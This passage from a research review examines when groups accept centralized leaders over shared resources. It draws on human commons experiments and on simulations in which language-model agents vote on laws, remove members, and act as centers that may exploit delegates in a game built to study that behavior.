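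The perceived cause of a shortage also matters. Van Vugt reports that in an experiment Samuelson published in 1991, people were less willing to accept a central authority when they blamed a shortage on other users' greed than when they blamed it on something like a change in the climate. This seems to conflict with the 1983 result, since greedy users overuse resources. But Messick and colleagues compared overuse with no overuse, while Samuelson compared two explanations of a shortage. People may want a leader because the resource is in danger, yet trust a leader less if they think the group is full of selfish people. Van Vugt suggests that they doubt an authority can stop such people, or fear that the authority itself will exploit the group.

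People who have seen a resource collapse may also want control over others without wanting a leader. In one of Webb's studies, a shared tree plantation collapsed from overuse, and about two thirds of participants were then willing to restrict which new rules the others could choose. Every participant had experienced the collapse, so the study cannot show that it caused this willingness.

### A smaller stock

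People can be less interested in rules when the resource they share is small. In *Does the Paradox of Plenty Exist?*, Leibbrandt and Lynham (2017) put 258 people in groups of three that shared either $20 or $100. In each of up to five periods, members could claim any part of what was left. At the end of each period, up to a fifth of the original pool moved into a safe account, where it earned 50 percent interest for the whole group.

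If nobody claimed anything, each member would earn $10 in a $20 group and $50 in a $100 group. If everyone claimed everything at once, each would earn $6.67 and $33.33, respectively. But a member who took the whole pool while the others held back would earn twice as much as under full restraint, so selfish people had a reason to take the money immediately.

Some groups could vote at the start of each period on how much of the pool to protect, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 20. The median vote was binding, and voting cost nothing.

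| | $20 pool | $100 pool |
|---|---|---|
| Average first-period claim, no vote | 37% of the pool | 68% of the pool |
| Average first-period claim, with a vote | 18% | 9% |
| Votes against any protection | 23.2% | 7.3% |
| Votes for full protection | 57.7% | 82.8% |
| Average earnings, no vote | $7.14 | $33.83 |
| Average earnings, with a vote | $8.79 | $46.73 |

Members of poor groups were 3.2 times as likely as members of rich groups to vote against any protection. They had less reason to want it, because being able to vote raised earnings by $1.65 per person in poor groups and $12.90 in rich ones. People also restrained themselves more when less money was at stake. Without a vote, 45 percent of those with a $20 pool claimed nothing in the first period, compared with 19 percent of those with a $100 pool.

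Leibbrandt and Lynham expected people to be more careful when a mistake would have serious consequences. They also suggest that some members of poor groups voted against protection because they were curious about what would happen and risked little.

This experiment differs from the one by Messick and colleagues in several ways:

| | Messick and colleagues | Leibbrandt and Lynham |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Reports of others' harvests | Size of the pool |
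| Resource | Regrew | Did not regrow |
| First vote | After harvesting | Before harvesting |
| Alternative to free access | A leader | An automatic limit |

The two results are compatible because people can want a leader more after seeing others overuse a resource, and still care less about protecting a resource that is worth little. The vote on protection also does not measure demand for centralized control, because the limit was automatic. An experiment to test whether stock size affects that demand would have to offer a leader as well as the automatic limit.

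AI agents read the size of a pool as a number in a prompt, and they may react to the number more than to the value it represents. An experimenter can check this by describing the $20 pool as 2,000 cents. If that changes the votes, the difference between rich and poor groups may partly reflect how the prompt expresses the amounts.

### A declining stock

When a shared stock shrinks from round to round, members get a warning that they don't get from a small but stable one. Andersson, Chang and Molina-Garzón (2020), in *Voluntary leadership and the emergence of institutions for self-governance*, studied how 128 forest users from villages in Bolivia and Uganda responded to this warning. Groups of eight shared a simulated forest of up to 100 trees for 15 rounds, with two new trees growing for every ten left standing. Participants chose their harvests privately but could talk throughout, and observers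 rated how much each group agreed on making common rules.

Groups agreed more when the forest had shrunk faster, with agreement about 5 percentage points higher for every additional ten trees lost over the previous two rounds. Decline was therefore associated with demand for rules, though not necessarily for centralized control.

The observers also noted who proposed a plan. Anyone could propose one, and nobody had to follow it. Andersson and colleagues called these leaders unselfish if they had harvested no more than was best for the group in the previous round. Agreement was 14 points higher on average in rounds with an unselfish leader, while selfish leaders made no significant difference.

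Unselfish leaders mattered most when the forest's decline was hard to notice. When the forest was barely shrinking and almost nobody spoke, their presence was associated with a 53-point increase in agreement. The effect disappeared when the forest shrank quickly or many members joined the discussion. Such leaders can matter less in a visible crisis because members already see why they need rules.

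However, the rate of decline depended on how much each group harvested, so the data cannot separate the effect of a shrinking forest from the effect of overuse. The researchers also did not assign leaders, and groups that were about to agree may have encouraged unselfish members to speak up.

Tom Tyler and Peter Degoey surveyed 400 people affected by the 1991 California water shortage and found that those who considered the shortage more severe were more willing to give the water authorities additional control. But these authorities already existed, and people may find it easier to extend the powers of a public agency than to put one of their equals in charge. Kopelman and colleagues add that people judged the authorities largely by whether they made decisions fairly.

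### Too little for everyone

Fishing less can restore an overused lake, but it cannot solve a shortage when even a well-managed lake yields too little for everyone. Gregory Rehm built GovSim-SelfGovern, the simulation in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, to include such shortages. In this version of the GovSim fishery, each of the five agents needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that catches less has to use its savings, and it permanently leaves the game if they run out.

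The agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can change catch limits, penalties, savings, the common treasury or who belongs to the group. Before the vote, the simulation tests each law on a copy of the lake and shows the agents a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority applies from then on.

The agents need 35 units per round in total. In the abundant setting, a full lake can replace 50. In the tight setting, the lake shrinks until it can replace only 32.5, though the earlier surplus is just enough to make up the difference. In the fatal setting, it shrinks until it can replace only 28, enough for four agents.

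Rehm tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, running each model five times in each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved. Agents voted out by the group did not count as starved, so a successful run could end with fewer than five agents.

| Setting | Successful runs without laws | Successful runs with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 52.5% | 75.0% |
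| Tight | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government helped under abundance, although the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no significant gain in either scarce setting. The agents had time to find a workable catch limit under abundance, but under scarcity they also had to plan ahead, share savings or remove a member.

Rehm then tried three changes in the fatal setting. In one, a single agent could enact laws without a vote. In another, the models reasoned longer before proposing laws and making decisions. In the third, the treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could distribute only by passing a law.

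| Fatal setting | Successful runs | Average number of agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| Reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 |

The averages are low because most runs ended with no agents left. Extended reasoning and the reserve each produced 11 successes in 40 runs. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while ten of the 11 with the reserve kept all five agents. A full lake at its smallest size falls short by seven units per round, so the reserve's 100 units could cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. With enough to feed everyone, agents almost stopped proposing to remove anybody.

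The dictator was less successful than either, and its advantage over majority voting could be due to chance. Every law to remove a member took effect under a dictator, compared with 3.4 percent under majority voting. But a dictator's group passed only 3.27 laws per run, compared with 3.73 for groups with majority voting and 10.62 for those with extended reasoning. A dictator that also reasons at length might do better, and testing one would show how much of the weak result comes from having so few laws.

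Rehm imposed this dictator, and the agents could not have appointed one themselves because their laws could not change the voting rule. The 15.0 percent is therefore evidence of how a group performs under a dictator in a severe shortage, not of whether a shortage makes agents want one. A direct test would let agents vote in all three settings on whether one of them should make the laws alone.

Such a vote might fail for the same reason that laws to remove members failed. Under majority voting, 17 percent of agents' 2,171 proposals across the three settings would have removed members whom the preview identified. Only 1.6 percent of these passed, compared with 35 percent of proposed catch limits. In the fatal setting, 91 of the 118 such laws agents proposed would have removed at least two members. This was more than necessary when the lake was full, although a group that had already overfished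 might have needed to shrink further. Only one of the 91 passed. Agents voted for their own removal 6 percent of the time, and those who would have stayed supported the removals only 18 percent of the time.

An agent that a ruler might harm could object to the ruler on similar grounds. But it might also prefer to let a ruler make a decision it does not want to make itself. The existing runs cannot show which motive is stronger.

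### How wording and previews change the vote

Scarcity made agents more willing to accept their own removal, but the wording of the prompt mattered more. Rehm gave the models 5,760 separate ballots on a law that would remove one named agent, either the voter or another member. With no added note, agents accepted their own removal 4 percent of the time under abundance, 8 percent in the tight setting and 34 percent in the fatal one. In the fatal setting, a short note about duty to the community raised this to 91 percent, while a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent.

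The environment thus changed approval by 30 percentage points, and the choice between two notes changed it by almost 90. If an experimenter writes "the community is in danger" in the scarcity prompt but not in the abundance prompt, any difference in votes might come from that phrase. The prompts should therefore differ only in the facts about the lake.

Agents were also sensitive to procedure. Support for removing another member fell by 28 points when agents read a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law on the ballot met none of these requirements. Support fell by only 10 points when agents read a note that the removed agent would not survive.

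The preview had a large effect too. Rehm took a law that agents had written during a run and changed when its removal would happen and what voters saw about it:

| What the ballot showed | Approval |
|---|---|
| Immediate removal of a named agent | 8.3% |
| Immediate removal of one unnamed agent | 15.0% |
| Later removal, with the future victim named | 32.6% |
| Later removal, with no removal in the preview | 54.7% |

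The second row comes from a follow-up, in which approval for immediately removing a named agent was 9.3 percent. Both naming the agent and making the removal immediate reduced approval. Naming the agent lowered approval of a later removal by 38.6 points when that agent was the voter and by 5.5 points when it was another agent.

Most agents voting on the unnamed, later removal noticed it. Two thirds mentioned it in their reasons when the ballot gave a one-sentence summary of the law, and 80 percent did when the ballot showed the full program code instead. Showing the code lowered approval of the later removal from 74.3 to 35.4 percent, but it also lowered approval of the immediate, named removal, from 12.3 to 4.2 percent.

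These results bear on any vote about a center. A ballot could name the agent that would take power, or create the office and fill it later. It could list the members a ruler would penalize immediately, or describe penalties that might come later. If the ballot format changes with the level of scarcity, the experimenter cannot tell whether the format or the scarcity affected the vote. This can happen by accident, because a penalty that depends on catch size may affect someone immediately in one setting and nobody in another. A safer design shows every group the same preview and the same example of what the center could do.

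### A rival group

None of the experiments above had groups compete with each other, so they cannot show whether an outside threat leads to centralization. The effect probably depends on how the groups compete. If two groups compete for a prize that goes to the one with the larger common fund, a leader who makes everyone contribute could help the group win. If they fish the same lake, a leader who limits the group's own catch may only leave more fish for the rival.

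Suppose each group takes 25 tons of fish a month from a full lake of 100 tons. The remaining 50 tons double, so the lake stays full. If the rival group starts taking 45 tons, only 30 remain, and they double to 60. To keep the lake full, the first group would have to cut its catch from 25 tons to 5. Its members might prefer a leader who negotiates with the rival, a ler over both groups, or no leader at all, so that they can catch as much as possible before the fish run out. An experimenter who lets them choose only a leader for their own group would miss any demand for a ruler over both.

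A rival may also change how members see one another. *Leader Endorsement in Social Dilemmas* (Van Vugt and De Cremer, 2002) argues that people who identify strongly with their group trust the others more and so see less need for a leader. In its experiments, people who thought of themselves mainly as individuals gave more support to leaders who could stop free riding, while those who thought of themselves as group members favored leaders who maintained good relationships. If a rival strengthens group identity, it could make members less interested in a leader who punishes free riders, and it could also make them want someone to represent them against the other group. Both predictions come from the theory and would need to be tested in an experiment with rival groups.

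Whether AI agents develop anything like a group identity is a separate question. Their response to a rival may depend on whether the prompt calls it "another group", "competitors" or "enemies". A single note strongly changed agents' votes in GovSim-SelfGovern, so an experimenter should start with the most neutral wording and test the other terms separately.

### Testing the conditions separately

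The five ways to reach 80 tons described at the start of this section could be the conditions of one experiment. Overuse, disease and a rival each remove an extra 10 tons from the same lake, so a difference in votes between these three conditions would suggest that the cause of the loss affects how agents vote. In the overuse condition, the program would control the two agents that take 15 tons each, and only the other three agents' votes would count. In the other conditions, only the votes of the three agents in the same positions should count.

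The small lake needs to be compared with a full lake of 100 tons to test the effect of stock size. It also needs to be compared with the same lake when each agent needs nine tons instead of seven, to test the effect of having too little for everyone. The small lake can replace 40 tons, which covers the 35 tons the agents need at seven each but not the 45 they need at nine.

Agents in every condition would choose among free access, an automatic catch limit, a majority vote on each month's catches, and a leader who sets them.

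Before the runs, the experimenter could register these predictions from the human results:

- More agents will choose a leader after overuse than in a full lake without overuse.
- More will choose a leader after a disease than after overuse, if agents share people's distrust of authority in a greedy group.
- Fewer will choose any binding rule in a small, stable lake than in a large one.
- More will choose the catch limit or the monthly vote than a leader in every condition.

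It is unclear from the human evidence whether a rival group, or a lake with too little for everyone, would raise or lower demand for a leader. For these conditions, the experimenter should register a two-sided test, which can detect a change in either direction.

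## Varying group size and shared costs

Adding agents to a group changes several things at once. Suppose a group costs one token per round to run, regardless of its size, and its members split that cost equally. The members can all monitor one another for free riding, or they can have one member do it.

| Members | Each member's share of the cost | Checks per round if all watch one another | Checks if one member watches the rest | Rise in each share if one member leaves |
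|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 6 | 2 | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 42 | 6 | 0.024 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 870 | 29 | 0.001 |

Large groups save the most by sharing costs and having one member do the monitoring, which favors a single center. But the center of a group of 30 loses almost nothing when one member leaves, so the threat of leaving does little to keep it honest. Agents who foresee this may prefer several smaller groups.

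### When watching one another costs too much

According to the review *Group Formation and the Evolution of Human Social Organization*, members of small groups can keep track of who contributes and respond to those who don't with anger, gossip or punishment, but this gets harder as groups grow. In *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups*, Hooper, Kaplan and Boone (2010) worked out the group size at which members would do better under a paid leader.

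Their model is a repeated public goods game in which each contribution costs *c* and produces *b* for the *n* members to share. Some members contribute only after someone has punished them. Others, the monitors, always contribute, check every other member in each round and punish those who gave nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability *w*. A single monitor in a group of reluctant members gains from its efforts if

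*b*/*n* − *c* − (*k* + *p*)(*n* − 1) + *w*/(1 − *w*) × [*b* − *c* − *k*(*n* − 1)] > 0

where *k* is the cost of checking one member and *p* the cost of punishing one. The terms before the fraction *w*/(1 − *w*) describe the first round, when the monitor contributes alone and punishes everybody else. The rest describes the later rounds, when everyone contributes and the monitor only has to check.

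A monitor gains in groups of up to 13 when the benefit is 2, the contribution cost is 1, the continuation probability is 0.9, each check costs 0.05, and each punishment costs 0.15. If checking and punishing cost twice as much, the limit falls to 7. Even within these limits, second-order free riders earn more than the monitors and can displace them.

A leader who does all the checking takes a share of what the contributions produce. If everyone contributes and pays willingly, the leader profits from any share above 2.5 percent, and members do better than they would without cooperation as long as the share is below 50 percent. Neither limit depends on group size, so a leader can still help when the group is too large for monitors.

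If candidates compete to lead, the leader's share of the output also shrinks as the group grows. Candidates underbid one another until the leader earns the same as everyone else, which means a share of 14 percent in a group with three ordinary members and 5 percent in a group with 20. If the 20 members cannot replace their leader, however, the leader can raise the share to almost 50 percent, earning nearly 19 tokens per round while the members earn almost nothing.

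Hooper and colleagues report similar outcomes when the total cost of peer monitoring grows only in proportion to group size, so this result does not depend on the many duplicate checks. A monitor in a larger group still gets a smaller share of the benefit when a free rider reforms.

AI agents may not face this problem. GovSim shows every agent the whole group's catches, so monitoring has no cost. If the monitoring cost in the model is set to zero and the other values stay the same, a monitor gains in groups of up to 54 instead of 13. To test whether monitoring costs lead agents to choose a center, an experimenter therefore has to charge them for each record they read.

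### The smallest constituency worth joining

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues leave monitoring costs aside and ask when a center that could exploit its members has a selfish reason not to. A constituency pays a fixed cost *κ* per round, which its *m* members, including the center, split equally. Each delegate, meaning each member other than the center, also loses *ℓ* per round by giving up control of its own decisions. An independent agent pays the whole of *κ* but keeps control. Joining an honest center is therefore worthwhile if

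*κ*/*m* + *ℓ* ≤ *κ*, or *m* ≥ *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*)

In the simulations, the fixed cost was 1 and the loss of control 0.6, so the formula gives 2.5, and a constituency needs at least three members. A delegate's total cost per round is 1 alone, 1.10 in a pair, and 0.93 in a constituency of three. If the loss of control is at least as large as the fixed cost, no constituency is large enough to be worth joining.

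### The largest constituency that exit can keep honest

The center can take *d* = 0.4 per round from any delegate. Nobody can leave for five rounds, so an exploited delegate stays at least that long, and after each round the game continues with probability *δ* = 0.99. The center's expected gain from exploiting one delegate from the start is

0.4 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) = 1.96

After the five rounds, the delegate leaves. The center's share of the fixed cost then rises from *κ*/*m* to *κ*/(*m* − 1), an increase of *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) per round. If nobody takes the delegate's place, the increase lasts for the rest of the game, an expected 0.99⁵ / 0.01 = 95.1 rounds. The center's expected loss is therefore 95.1*κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)).

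| Members | What a delegate pays under an honest center | Center's gain from exploiting one delegate | Center's loss when that delegate leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.96 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.8 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

Up to seven members, the center loses more than it gains, so honesty pays. From eight members on, exploitation pays. A constituency is therefore both worth joining and likely to have an honest center if it has three to seven members. The general condition for honesty is

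*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδᴸ* / (*d*(1 − *δᴸ*))

where *L* is the number of rounds before anyone can leave and *α* is the probability that an exploited delegate notices and then leaves. In the simulations *α* was 1, and the right-hand side is 48.5. Seven members satisfy the condition (7 × 6 = 42), but eight do not (8 × 7 = 56).

The center cannot get around this limit by exploiting several delegates together, because each departure increases the center's loss from the next. Larger constituencies are still possible, but the prospect of losing one member gives their centers too little reason to be honest.

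### Why several centers may be needed

If all 30 agents are to belong to constituencies of three to seven members, they need at least five centers, because four constituencies of seven hold only 28. They can have at most ten, with three members each. A different fixed cost changes these numbers:

| Fixed cost per round | Constituency sizes that are worth joining and honest | Possible number of centers for 30 agents |
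|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – |
| 0.75 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 7 | 5 to 10 |
| 1.5 | 2 to 9 | 4 to 15 |
| 18 | 2 to 30 | 1 to 15 |

A higher fixed cost gives agents more reason to join a center, and the center loses more when a member leaves. But a center can be honest only if the fixed cost grows roughly with the square of its constituency's size. If the gain from exploitation stays at 0.4, a single honest center for all 30 agents becomes possible only when the fixed cost reaches about 18.

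The number of agents also affects how many constituencies can form. At a fixed cost of 1, five agents can form only one constituency of at least three members. Six or seven agents can form one or two, and eight or more need at least two for all of them to delegate to honest centers. Competing centers therefore cannot form under these costs in a simulation with five agents, like the original GovSim, whatever the agents prefer.

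These calculations show which arrangements are possible, and agents may still settle into others.

### Thirty agents, one fixed cost

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran the game ten times with 30 GPT-6 Luna agents, using the costs worked through above. The prompt told each agent to maximize its own total payoff and called exploitation "alternative treatment". Centers could start exploiting delegates in any round. After each five-round epoch, the program removed all exploited delegates from their constituencies. Centers then chose whether to continue, and the remaining delegates chose whether to stay. Agents without a center could volunteer to become one, and the program picked one volunteer at random. The others joined a center or stayed independent.

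Five runs began with one randomly chosen agent as the center of all 30 agents. The other five began with independent agents, one of which could become a center before the first round. Each run lasted 20 epochs.

| | Started under one center | Started independent |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric epochs | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in constituencies of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time under exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
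| Centers' share of the gains from delegation | 104.4% | 91.9% |
| Delegates' share of the gains | −4.4% | 8.1% |

Of the 200 epochs, 117 counted as polycentric, but an epoch could qualify without the agents finding the arrangement the model describes. It needed at least two constituencies of three to seven members, so two constituencies of three alongside one of 24 would be enough. Honest delegation for everyone would have taken at least five centers, and agents spent less than a third of their time in constituencies of the right size. Some constituencies grew to 14 members before they broke up.

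The rules also pushed the agents toward several centers. Exploited delegates had to leave and could not immediately rejoin the same center, and a new center could appear after every epoch. The runs therefore do not show that agents would have chosen to leave. They also do not show how outcomes change with the number of agents or the fixed cost, since both were the same in all ten runs.

The centers' share of the gains can exceed 100 percent because exploitation can leave delegates worse off than independent agents. Each delegate saves the group a fixed cost of 1 and loses 0.6 in control, a net gain of 0.4. An honest center with six delegates would receive 36 percent of the total gain. But an exploited delegate loses 0.6 in control, 0.4 to the center and its share of the fixed cost, which together exceed the fixed cost of 1 it would bear alone. In the runs that started under one center, delegates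 as a group would have done better if everyone had stayed independent.

### Replacement members and the threat of leaving

In the simulations, all exploited delegates left, as the model assumes, but centers still exploited their members about half the time. The model also assumes that nobody replaces a delegate who leaves, whereas centers in the simulations could attract new members and regain former ones. Each time a former member chose where to go, it had a 50 percent chance of regaining the option to rejoin the center it had left.

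A center loses much less from a departure if it can fill the vacancy. In a constituency of seven, it loses 2.26 from a permanent departure but only 0.11 from a five-round vacancy, which is less than the 1.96 it gains from exploitation. In a constituency of three, the loss falls from 15.8 to 0.78. If centers can fill every vacancy after five rounds, no constituency size satisfies both conditions, because honesty benefits the center more than exploitation only in pairs, and pairs are too small to be worth joining.

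Honesty would be worthwhile in a constituency of three only if vacancies lasted at least 14 rounds. In a constituency of seven, they would have to last 200 rounds, twice the length of a run.

The researchers let members return because a permanent ban would gradually have used up the agents' options and could have split the groups for reasons unrelated to their decisions. This suits a study of how groups form, but the runs therefore do not test the formula under its own assumptions. An experimenter could vary how soon centers can refill vacancies while keeping the rest of the game the same. If exploitation falls as vacancies last longer, the prospect of replacements probably contributed to the exploitation.

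### The same power in the hands of two models

The agents' written reasons suggest that some of them did think about replacements. The researchers gave the larger GPT-6 Sol the same decisions that Luna had faced, with the same history, but did not carry out Sol's choices.

| | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered to become a center (4,551 decisions) | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Began exploiting at least one more delegate (1,988 decisions) | 31.8% | 41.8% |
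| The same, in constituencies of 3 to 7 | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| The same, in constituencies of 8 or more | 28.0% | 44.0% |

In 440 situations, Sol exploited a delegate and Luna did not. An automatic analysis of their stated reasons found that Luna mostly discussed the higher costs after members left, while Sol mostly discussed members who would stay, return or replace those who left. These explanations do not establish what caused the decisions, but Sol's reasoning fits the rules of this game better because departures were often temporary.

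As predicted, both models exploited more in constituencies above the limit of seven, but they also exploited often below it. Luna's overall rate was higher than its rate in either of the two size ranges, so it must have exploited most often in pairs. This seems to be the opposite of what was predicted, since a center with one delegate has the most to lose. The center may have expected to lose that delegate anyway, because a delegate in a pair would save money by leaving.

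Sol's exploitation rate was 16 percentage points higher than Luna's in runs that began with independent agents, but only 2 points higher in runs that began under one center. Sol only reacted to situations that Luna agents had created, so the comparison cannot show how a population of Sol agents would develop.

### What five runs per start can show

Epochs in the same run are not independent, because each one starts with the constituencies and memories left by the previous one. The 100 epochs for each start are therefore closer to five observations than to 100, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the differences without testing their statistical significance.

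All five runs with each start became polycentric at some point, so this outcome does not depend on one lucky set of random draws. But five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it happens, since five out of five is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 48 percent.

The two starts are harder to compare because there were only five pairs of runs, with the same random draws for both runs in a pair. Even if exploitation had been lower in all five pairs when agents started independent, a test that counts only the direction of each difference would give a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Six pairs with differences in the same direction would give 0.03. The most consistent reported difference is that delegates lost from delegation in four of the five runs that started under one center and gained in all five that started independent.

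The 1,988 decisions used to compare Luna and Sol also come from only ten runs. An experimenter should calculate the difference between the models for each run and see how much it varies across runs.

### Whether size creates rulers or rulers create size

*From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy* (Perret, Hart and Powers, 2020) notes that larger and more productive human groups tend to shift to centralized decision-making. A successful leader can also make a group grow, so size may not be the cause of the shift.

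*An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) simulates this feedback. In the model, groups try to produce a surplus together, for example by building an irrigation system. The probability of success falls as a group grows, but it falls more slowly in groups with a leader. With the values the paper uses to illustrate the spread of leadership, a group of 20 succeeds 82 percent of the time with a leader and 14 percent without one. A successful group can feed more people, so it grows. Groups settled at about 40 people without leaders and grew to as many as 80 with them.

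Growth then made leadership hard to undo, because everyone competed for the same space and the larger groups with leaders crowded out anyone who tried to live without one. When a surplus produced little population growth, leadership could spread but did not last. Leaders also kept more of the surplus when moving to another group was harder.

Powers and Lehmann assumed in their model that leaders help larger groups coordinate, so its results are not evidence that leaders do. When the researchers made this advantage small, groups in the model stayed leaderless.

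It is hard to tell from data on existing groups whether growth leads to centralized control or centralized control allows growth. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* reanalyzes data on 44 societies and finds a jump in the number of social institutions at a community size of about 300. Formal administrative and judicial arrangements appear only in the larger communities. But these arrangements may have helped those communities grow, and the number of institutions does not show how few people controlled them.

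Frey and Sumner (2019), in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*, studied a setting more like competing constituencies. They tracked 5,216 amateur servers for the video game Minecraft, each with an administrator who by default made all the rules. Players could easily leave. Administrators set the maximum number of players and could install software to, for example, ban troublemakers, protect property or give themselves more power.

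Among the 1,837 servers with more than one regular player, larger ones had more rules that strengthened the administrator. Each additional such rule was associated with a maximum size about 8 percent larger. These rules did not significantly predict how many players kept coming back, on either small or large servers, but rules for managing computing resources did on larger servers.

Frey and Sumner nevertheless suggest that players prefer concentrated authority, because those who dislike it can easily switch servers. Their results fit that explanation, but they would look the same if administrators of large servers wanted more control and players did not mind. Every server started with a ruler, so the data show how much power rulers give themselves as communities grow, but not whether equals would appoint a ruler. Because thousands of these rulers compete for players, control can be centralized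 within each community but polycentric across all of them.

### Changing size alone

An experiment can set group size directly, but other conditions may change with it. *Endogenous Authority and Enforcement in Public Goods Games* (Lim and Zhang, 2020) compared groups of four and eight. Members played 15 rounds without an authority, then 15 in which they could buy lottery tickets for the right to punish. The winner could fine one member up to three times what the group had spent on tickets. Having an authority raised contributions in groups of both sizes, and the efficiency gain was significantly larger in groups of eight.

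Larger groups thus benefited more from an authority, but the experiment did not measure whether they had a stronger preference for one. Members could decide how much to spend on becoming the authority, but they could not vote against having one.

Varying group size can also change payoffs, because a fixed return per member makes each token worth more to a larger group. In the instructions for groups of eight, each token returned 1.5 points to every member, or 12 points in total. The same return per member would produce only 6 points in a group of four. An authority that gets one more token from a free rider therefore adds more value in the larger group, even if it is no better at enforcing contributions there.

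Detemple and Kosfeld avoided this problem by fixing the multiplier at 2.4, so an institution covering the same fraction of a group was equally profitable at every size. Their larger groups still almost never agreed unanimously on an institution. Individual members of larger groups were no more opposed to institutions that covered almost everyone than members of smaller ones, but a larger group was more likely to contain someone who objected. If each member has a 10 percent chance of objecting, four members all agree 66 percent of the time and twelve only 28 percent. When a single member can block an authority, a larger group can therefore be less likely to create one even if it would benefit more from having it.

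In the delegation game, the number of agents does not affect the largest honest constituency, because each constituency has its own fixed cost. An experimenter could therefore test population size separately by running the game with 7 and with 28 agents, both at a fixed cost of 1. Seven agents can all delegate honestly to one center, while 28 need at least four centers.

The larger population also gives centers more outsiders to recruit. If there are only seven agents, all in one constituency, a center that drives out a delegate cannot replace it. With 28 agents, a center of a seven-member constituency could have 21 outsiders to recruit from. The experimenter could therefore preregister two predictions: that centers of seven-member constituencies will exploit more in the larger population, and that this difference will disappear when the program stops centers from replacing members who leave.

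## Varying exit, elections and the rewards of office

A condition that helps a center arise may not help it last. If members can leave at any time, for example, they risk little by joining, so more of them may try a center, but they will also leave a bad one sooner. Counting the rounds in which a group has a leader would not show how long each leader lasts. Over 20 rounds, a group that keeps the same leader for ten rounds would have the same count as a group that appoints ten different leaders and dismisses each after one round.

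How long control lasts may depend on whether members can leave, whether they can replace the leader, and what the leader gains from office. An election can replace the leader without weakening the office, whereas members who move to a leaderless group are no longer subject to either.

### Leaving a leader who does not ask

In two experiments, Van Vugt, Jepson and colleagues (2003), in *Autocratic leadership in social dilemmas*, tested whether people leave a leader who makes decisions without consulting them. The first involved 87 students in England, who each believed they were in a group of six. Everyone received £3 per round, and if at least four members invested theirs, all six won a £5 bonus. Each group had a leader from outside the group, whose messages the researchers had written in advance:

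- An autocratic leader took the money of four members without asking anyone.
- A democratic leader asked for volunteers, and took money from others only if fewer than four came forward.
- A laissez-faire leader took money only from volunteers.

After three rounds, the students could stay with the leader or move to a group that had none. The second experiment had 126 students in groups of three and ran for eight rounds.

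| Leader | Left, first experiment | Left, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Autocratic | 11 of 30 (37%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Democratic | 3 of 28 (11%) | 9 of 51 (18%) |
| Laissez-faire | 1 of 29 (3%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |

A group of six that loses 37 percent of its members has fewer than four left, too few to win the bonus. Control was equally centralized under the autocratic and democratic leaders, since both had the final say and could take money from someone who had not volunteered. But people stayed far more often with the democratic leader, who asked first.

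The second experiment also tested whether people left because they disliked paying. The leader took a participant's money in either two or six of the eight rounds, a difference of £12. Of those who paid six times, 36.5 percent left, compared with 20.4 percent of those who paid twice, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Leadership style had a clearer effect, which did not depend on how often people had paid.

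Van Vugt and colleagues caution that fewer people might have left if their group had elected its autocratic leader. They also cite an experiment by Toshio Yamagishi in which people who contributed a lot were especially likely to leave when they gave up little by doing so. Exit can therefore deprive a group of its largest contributors as well as punish its leader.

AI agents may not leave even when they can. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide points for ten rounds. When agents could then move to a richer group for free, they did not leave on their own, although many agents running on weaker models moved if the richer group invited them. Neither group had a ruler to escape from, but the result suggests that a center could keep its members because they never consider leaving. An experimenter can test this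 by having a rival center invite them. The delegation game of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, in which the threat of exit can keep only small constituencies honest, does not show whether agents would choose to leave, because the program removed exploited members itself.

### How an election can strengthen a leader

Elections let members remove a leader, but they can also make members more willing to obey one. Researchers tested this with 85 members of community forests in Ethiopia, split into groups of five. Each group shared an imaginary forest of 101 trees, and each member could cut up to ten per round while the forest was large. The number of remaining trees grew by 10 percent per round, up to the original 101. Members earned money for every tree they cut and shared the value of those left at the end.

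After ten rounds without any rule, the groups received a new forest and the advice that cutting two trees each was best for the group. Someone then decided whether to add a penalty for cutting more than two:

| Who decided on the penalty | Number of groups | Harvest rate compared with the first ten rounds | Decisions that kept to two trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elected leader | 5 | 39% lower | 68% |
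| A randomly chosen leader | 3 | 16% higher | 45% |
| A majority vote | 4 | 39% lower | 65% |
| The researchers, at random | 5 | higher | 55% |

The leaders had little power. They could not inspect or punish anyone, and they harvested like everyone else. If they adopted the penalty, the researchers checked one random member per round, and that member lost two trees for each one cut above the limit. Each member had a one-in-five chance of being checked, so the average penalty for cutting an extra tree was only 0.4 trees, and cutting it was still profitable.

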